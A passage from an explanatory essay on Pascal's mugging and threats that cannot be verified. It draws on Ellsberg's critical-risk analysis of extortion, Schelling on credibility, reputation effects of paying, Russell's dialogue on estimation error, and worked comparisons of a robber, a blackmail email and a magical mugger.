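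The snow would be surprising, but it fits what we know about weather, while the magic would overturn our understanding of the world. Kaczmarek first considers ignoring an outcome if accepting it would require a large enough change to one's model of the world. This rule fails when someone is torn between two models. Suppose a homemade device will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true. Nobody should switch it on if the two theories are equally likely. But the disaster is so far-fetched on the rival theory that, averaged across both theories, it might seem far-fetched enough to ignore.

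In his final version, an outcome is therefore outlandish if it happens only in models that together receive a tiny share of a person's credence. She may ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't have to. Slicing threatens this rule less, because she adds up the models' credences before judging whether the total is tiny. But this part of the theory needs a threshold after all, for how small a share counts as tiny.

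On Martin Smith's normic theory, a risk is small if the harm would happen only in very abnormal circumstances, which would need a great deal of explanation, rather than if its probability is low. He thinks a person may either ignore such a risk or count it in the usual way. Kaczmarek expects Martin Smith to disagree with him about the warlord's offer, presumably because snow at dawn in Los Angeles would be abnormal.

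On the normic theory, the villagers can't make the danger from the dam disappear by dividing the year into shorter periods. If a burst at some particular moment wouldn't be very abnormal, neither would a burst during the year. But the theory has trouble explaining how many separate risks add up to a greater one, an objection Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson pressed in 2024. Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that reinterpreting the theory, especially its notion of maximal risk, can partly avoid the criticism.

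Both tests give the victim a reason to treat the mugger differently from a robber whose gun probably isn't loaded. Loaded guns are a normal part of the world, unlike powers from outside the Matrix. The reversed threat requires the same powers, so she can ignore both without deciding which is more likely. The mugger could tell a more ordinary story, for example that he has hidden a bomb, but ordinary means can do only so much harm. Kaczmarek observes that a mugger who keeps raising the stakes must eventually claim something fantastic. If the buildings then rise into the air, his powers are no longer far-fetched, and she has to estimate the risks again. She may also choose to take far-fetched possibilities into account from the start, but then she still has to compare the threat with its reverse.

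## How should one respond to a demand backed by an unverifiable threat?

So far the mugger's victim has had to decide how to respond to only one demand. But people who make threats choose their victims partly by how they expect them to respond, so her response may also affect how many more threats she receives. She therefore needs a policy for responding to threats in general, as well as an answer to this one.

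### How likely does punishment have to be?

In December 1958, a grey-haired woman passed a note to a teller in a New York bank. It said that the glass on his ledge held acid, that she would throw it in his face if he refused, and that she had two men with her and somebody would get shot. Casselman relates in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* that the teller handed over $3,420 in a paper bag. She dropped the bag on the sidewalk outside and ran away when somebody tried to return it.

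In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) used this robbery to explain threats as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish him.

The victim does best if he resists and nothing happens, worse if he complies, and worst if he resists and is punished. Casselman sets the damage from these outcomes at 0, 20 and 100. If p is the probability of punishment after a refusal, the expected damage is 100 × p from resisting and 20 from complying. The two are equal when p is 1/5. Ellsberg called this probability the critical risk. The victim should comply if he thinks punishment is more likely than that, and resist otherwise.

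If a victim loses c by complying and H if punished, the critical risk is c / H. This is the difference-in-risk formula for a victim who is sure that complying will keep him safe. If he still faces a chance q of punishment after complying, the critical risk rises to c / H + q. So a teller for whom c / H was 20%, and who thought that one in twenty victims who complied got acid in the face anyway, should have refused unless the risk of punishment for refusing was above 25%.

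A loss of 20 seems high for a teller, since the money wasn't his. If handing it over had been a loss of only 1 on the same scale, his critical risk would have been 1%, and he would have been right to pay even if he was almost sure that the woman was bluffing. The bank would have preferred him to take more risk. According to Tim Harford's column on the case, reprinted as InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), this is why banks introduced locks, alarms, cameras and other systems that their staff couldn't override. If the safe has a lock that the teller can't open, he can't hand over its contents, however frightened he is.

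A threatener can lower his victim's critical risk by asking for less or by threatening more. The mugger from outside the Matrix does both. If he demands one dollar and threatens a harm equivalent to losing 10^20 dollars, the critical risk is 10^-20.

Threatening more can also backfire if the target can attack instead of giving in. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considered a Soviet government that fears an American nuclear strike and can either wait or strike first. If the government values peace at 100, striking first at 40, and suffering an American first strike at 0, then striking first is better than waiting when the chance of an American strike is above 60%.

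Suppose the United States now puts missiles in Europe. They would do great damage if the Americans fired first, but a surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would add little to retaliation. If suffering an American first strike is now worth −50 to the Soviet government and striking first is worth 38, its critical risk falls from 60% to about 41%. A weaker suspicion of an American attack would then be enough to make it strike. Ellsberg argued for weapons that could survive an attack, because they make striking first less attractive to the other side without making it as afraid to wait as vulnerable missiles do.

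### How threateners make themselves believed

To succeed, a threatener has to persuade his victim that the probability of punishment is above the critical risk. This is difficult because carrying out the punishment usually leaves the threatener worse off. As InvestSMART points out, the woman in the bank would have gained nothing by throwing acid, and she would have faced a longer prison sentence. If the teller had refused, the woman's best move would have been to take the glass and try another bank.

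Ellsberg called this the built-in implausibility of threats and described four ways around it. A threatener can commit himself irrevocably to punishing the victim, or put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down. He can make the victim unsure what the threatener's rational choice would be. Or he can appear or be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. An elderly woman who robs a bank with a glass of liquid already appears somewhat irrational, which makes her threat more credible.

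Schelling observed that a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the person who makes it. Pedestrians who cross against the light, for example, stop trucks by walking in front of them. A collision would hurt the pedestrian much more than the driver, but the driver only has to believe that the pedestrian won't step back. Schelling explained the West's failure to intervene in Hungary in 1956 in a similar way. Western governments thought the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, that Hungary wasn't worth the risk, even though they didn't think it was stronger than they were or that a war would hurt them more. In Ellsberg's terms, the probability of war was above their critical risk.

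Schelling also noted that it doesn't always help to be fully rational, or to seem so. But a reputation for madness has a drawback for the threatener. Suppose a robber's victim thinks there is a 5% chance he'll shoot her if she refuses to pay and a 1% chance he'll shoot her even if she pays. If he behaves strangely, and she raises those estimates to 10% and 8%, paying now reduces her risk by 2 percentage points instead of 4, so she has less reason to hand over her wallet even though she is more frightened.

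A strategist should threaten no more harm than he needs to, because the threat may fail or the threatened disaster may happen by accident. Without these risks, there would seem to be no upper limit on the harm one could threaten, since nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds, as Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain in their analysis of the Cuban missile crisis. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens 3^^^^3 deaths to get five dollars, which is far more than he needs, so he either doesn't mind causing those deaths by mistake or doesn't expect to cause any.

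Ellsberg's techniques are of little use to this mugger because they are meant to persuade a victim that the threatener is willing to punish her, while this victim mainly doubts that he is able to. If killing simulated people takes him no effort, his threat has little of the implausibility that Ellsberg described. He needs to demonstrate his powers, which he doesn't offer to do.

### What does it cost to be known as a payer?

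*Factors of extortion scenarios* compares a single act of extortion to ordinary bargaining. Once someone has made a threat, both sides do better by agreeing on a payment than if the extortionist carries it out. The paper adds that, in practice, the victim's response also sends a signal to other people.

Suppose that each payment of c attracts r further demands of the same size on average, and that the victim pays those too. Her total cost is

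c + r × c + r² × c + ... = c / (1 − r),

provided r is less than 1. If r is 0.9, a demand for five dollars really costs her 50 dollars, and if r is 0.99, it costs her 500. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and she goes on paying until she has nothing left. A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* imagined someone who owned all the money in the world and paid ten dollars each time for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a reward. That person would still have a 94% chance of going broke without winning anything.

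The extra demands can be dangerous as well as expensive. In the street robbery, refusing had an expected cost of 50,000 dollars and complying had an expected cost of 10,100. Suppose robbers know who pays, and rob a known payer n times for every time they rob a known refuser. A policy of paying is then better only if

p × H > n × (c + q × H).

If n is 5, the payer's expected cost is 50,500 dollars and the refuser's is still 50,000, so refusing has become slightly better. Only 500 dollars of the payer's cost is money she hands over. The other 50,000 comes from the 1% chance, in each of five robberies, that the robber shoots her after she pays.

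A street robber usually knows nothing about his victim's past, so n is close to 1 and the victim should hand over the wallet. For companies and governments, n may be much larger because their payments often become public.

This argument is weaker against the mugger from outside the Matrix. If we use the earlier figures and ignore the reversed threat, refusing one mugger costs his victim 100,000 dollars in expectation, while paying him costs her one dollar. If her reputation for paying attracts a thousand muggers instead of one, she loses 1,000 dollars, which is still much less. Refusing would be the better policy only if paying attracted more than 100,000 muggers, and any of them could raise that number by threatening more harm.

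Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, makes the same point about promises in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people who reason as he does, and that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal is delighted, because each wallet he gives away has an expected return of 100 happy days, and more muggers mean more expected happiness. Only someone who already thinks that a tiny chance of a vast reward can't make up for almost certain ruin can object to paying on that ground.

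Pascal has one reason to hold back by his own standards, which is that he can't spend the same money twice. A commenter on Bostrom's version observed that a person who pays every mugger will probably lose everything before meeting an honest one. Suppose Pascal has one wallet left and sees a 1% chance of later meeting a mugger who promises just as much and is 1,000 times more credible. Keeping the wallet for that mugger is worth 1% of 100,000 days, or 1,000 days, compared with 100 for giving it away now, so he should wait. However, he is only saving the wallet for another mugger, and today's mugger can still get it by promising twenty times as much.

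### Refusing all threats

A person known to refuse every threat gives extortionists no reason to threaten her. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Yudkowsky's version of the problem disappears for someone who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides.

This goes too far, because the mugger has already made his threat. He may not have heard of her policy or believed it, or he may not care about money. Her policy doesn't change the risk of refusing him now. It is valuable because it deters threats, but it can deter only people who know about it and believe she will stick to it even when paying would be better for her.

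The policy also has to deter people who could carry out their threats if it is to reduce the danger. Deterring swindlers saves her some money but prevents no deaths, since they had no power to kill anyone. Suppose the policy deters 99% of genuine threateners, and so lowers her credence that she will refuse one from 10^-15 to 10^-17. For a harm of 10^20 dollars, her expected loss from refusing is still 1,000 dollars, if she leaves out the reversed threat. The policy would have to deter more than 99.999% of them to bring that loss below one dollar. She knows too little about such beings to say whether it would deter any of them, or whether some would threaten her because she was famous for refusing.

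If she made an exception for threats so large that no policy is worth the risk of refusing them, the mugger could get her to comply by making his threat large enough. Her policy would then protect her only from people who make smaller threats.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that an artificial intelligence could rewrite its goals to make itself immune to blackmail. Its refusal to give in might then be easier to believe, but the change would deter blackmailers only if they could observe it. Blackmail is also hard to define, according to the paper. Someone dividing $100 with the AI who refuses to accept less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who insists on $50 is being reasonable, and so is a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

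A policy of refusing threats doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, because he doesn't threaten anyone. He offers Pascal a trade that would benefit them both if he were telling the truth. To turn him away, Pascal would need a policy against offers as well, and a policy that rejected all long shots would reject many sensible investments.

The discussion of Bostrom's version suggests a more selective policy of paying only when there is some independent evidence of the claimed power. Somebody asked whether cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, was more like magic or a speculative investment. The reply was that a cryonics company can at least show that other people trust it, that its process has some scientific basis, and that a life insurer will deal with it. The mugger can show nothing similar. A person who follows this policy can refuse both muggers without having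 to decide what counts as blackmail. She will occasionally turn down somebody who was telling the truth, and if she puts no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, she can't say that her policy has the higher expected utility.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

Planning ahead doesn't by itself stop Pascal from handing over his money. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal decides to choose the best plan today and bind himself to it tomorrow. But if every offer he expects to receive will be worth accepting when it comes, the best plan is to accept them all.

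Arnauld then asks how sure Pascal is that he will judge the probabilities correctly in a dark alley, where small misjudgments matter a great deal at this scale. Suppose that Pascal's evidence about tomorrow's mugger will support a credence of either 10^-16 or 10^-20, with equal probability, and that his guess at which is no better than chance. Whichever figure he settles on, the credence his evidence supports averages about 5 × 10^-17. The mugger asks for his estimate and then promises enough happy days that, by that estimate, handing over the wallet, which is worth one day, has an expected return of 1.5 days.

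| Pascal's estimate | Happy days promised | Expected days by his estimate | Expected days after allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10^-20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 | 7,500 |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. A surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, and the mugger who seems less honest has promised more to compensate for it. Pascal still finds this bizarre. The allowance for error also protects him only from modest offers. If a mugger promises an apparent return of 100 days, correcting the higher estimate reduces the return to 50, and Pascal should still pay.

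Pascal objects that if he knows his estimates are worthless, he should ignore them and keep the average. Arnauld agrees, if the estimates are completely worthless. But Pascal has some ability to judge people, so he should give his impressions some weight, and he may misjudge how much.

In Arnauld's next example, the errors are more realistic, and Pascal is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. A person who makes such errors will overestimate small probabilities on average, because the average of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 is 3.7 × 10^-15, nearly four times the middle value. That person should plan to correct for this.

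In this example, the credence that Pascal's evidence supports is centered on 10^-16, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his errors have a standard deviation of three. Russell reports that Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225. This correction would make him refuse an apparent return of 100 days but not one of 1,000. He should multiply an estimate of 10^-20 by about 1,500.

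These figures don't seem to follow from the assumptions. If Pascal's estimate is 10^-12, the exponent that his evidence supports has an average of about −14.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.66. But his expected gain depends on the average probability, not the average exponent, and the few largest probabilities dominate that average. By the usual formula for a distribution of this shape, the exponent of the average probability is

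−14.8 + 1.15 × 1.66² = −11.6.

Pascal should multiply his estimate of 10^-12 by about 2.6 instead of dividing it by 225, and he should accept the 100-fold return. He should scale down only estimates above about 4 × 10^-12, so allowing for his errors protects him even less than the dialogue suggests.

The dialogue's general conclusions don't depend on these numbers. Whether Pascal should be more or less willing to pay depends on the kinds and sizes of mistakes he makes. Whatever correction he makes for them, a large enough promise will outweigh it. Arnauld thinks the lesson is more useful to donors who must choose between anti-malaria nets and a speculative project that might help far more people. Although nobody is inventing numbers to exploit them, donors who tend to overestimate small chances of success should plan to scale their estimates down.

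The same corrections apply to threats, with days of misery in place of days of happiness. They apply equally to the reversed threat, so they don't show which of the two is larger.

### Threats that people actually receive

Robbers, hoaxers and extortionists make enough threats that a good record of them could replace some of this guesswork. The record would have to show how often threats were carried out after victims paid and after they refused. Imagine 10,000 bomb threats with a demand for money, half of which the victims pay. If bombs go off in six of the cases where they refuse and four of the cases where they pay, one threat in 1,000 is real. But the risk is 0.12% after a refusal and 0.08% after a payment, a difference of 0.04 percentage points.

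Even that figure could mislead, because people are more likely to pay when a threat looks serious, which makes paying look more dangerous than it is.

The bomb figures are invented. This report has no official counts of bomb threats, extortion messages or claims to possess a nuclear device, and no official account of the signs that assessors look for. A few bank robberies from the 1950s can't be used to estimate a rate, because newspapers don't choose their stories at random, but they illustrate that appearing able to carry out a threat may be weak evidence of being able to. According to InvestSMART, one robber convinced a teller that the comb in his waistband was a gun. Another left with 5,000 dollars after waving what looked like a grenade, and a third carried out two hold-ups with only a polite note. The woman with the glass was found to be carrying tap water when she was caught during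 a second robbery.

A sign of power is useful if people who have the power show it much more often than people who are bluffing. A glass of clear liquid fails this test, since anyone can fill one from a tap. If the woman had let a drop burn a hole in the note, the teller would have had much better evidence. Likewise, when a stranger says he has a bomb or a nuclear device, the confidence and detail of his message matter less than whether someone without the device could have written it.

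People who receive ordinary threats also have choices besides paying and doing nothing. Someone who gets a bomb threat can call the police and leave the building. If leaving costs her 1,000 dollars in lost work and makes her as safe as paying 50,000 would, she should leave, and the extortionist earns nothing. The victim of the mugger from outside the Matrix can't flee or get help, so she can only pay or do nothing.

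The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner pointed out that when a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret, the victim can threaten in return to go to the police, unless he is himself a criminal. Once the secret is out, the victim has nothing to lose by reporting the crime. If he reports it first, the blackmailer can't reveal the secret without risking a longer sentence. Reporting the crime, or threatening to, protects the victim less well when the police can't find the blackmailer, such as the anonymous sender of an email.

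### A robber, an email and a mugger

The table compares three demands, using assumed probabilities. A robber points a gun at a woman and demands her wallet, which holds 100 dollars. The sender of an anonymous email that went to a million people claims to have filmed her through her computer's camera and threatens to send the video to everyone she knows unless she pays 1,000 dollars. The mugger from outside the Matrix asks for one dollar.

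| | Armed robber | Mass-mailed email | Magical mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the power | She can see the gun | None | None but his word |
| Harm threatened | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $10^20 |
| Risk if she refuses | 22.5% | 0.005% | Tiny |
| Risk if she pays | 4.5% | 0.002% | Tiny, and perhaps as large |
| Expected loss that paying avoids | $180,000 | $1.50 | Unknown, even whether it is a gain |
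| Cost of paying once | $100 | $1,000 | $1 |
| What a policy of paying invites | Few extra robberies | More emails, and repeat demands | A demand from anyone who knows the story |

The robber's figures come from the earlier example, except that seeing a gun raises the chance that he has a loaded one from 20% to 90% (it could still be a toy or unloaded). Both risks are 4.5 times as high as before, so the difference in risk is 18%. She should hand over the wallet, because the difference is large and a policy of paying robbers leads to few further robberies. The next robber won't know about the policy and has to show up in person and risk arrest.

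The email's sender can't have filmed a million people, though his threat seems better documented than the mugger's, since computer cameras exist and people do hack into them. Say the chance that he has a video of her is 1 in 10,000, and that if he has one, he would release it half the time after a refusal and a fifth of the time after a payment. Paying 1,000 dollars then saves her 1.50 dollars in expectation. Refusing won't provoke him either, because he expects nearly everyone to ignore him. If one recipient in 10,000 pays, he collects 100,000 dollars, so her own policy hardly affects whether he sends another batch. But if she pays, he has reason to ask her again.

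Her answer could change if the email contained a picture from a real video. The chance that he has the power would then be close to 1, and paying would lower the risk by 30%, which is worth 15,000 dollars. But he can keep a copy, so her decision also depends on how often he will come back. If each payment leads to another demand with a probability of 90%, and she has to pay every time to get the same protection, her expected cost is 10,000 dollars and paying is still worthwhile. At 95%, it is 20,000 dollars, and she should refuse.

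The mugger offers no more evidence than the email's sender does. His victim can't tell whether refusing is more dangerous than paying, whereas the email's recipient has some idea of what blackmailers want. A policy of paying would also expose the victim to the same demand from anyone who can repeat the mugger's story without spending or risking anything. Someone who requires independent evidence of a power before paying for protection from it should refuse the mugger, as she refuses the blackmailer.
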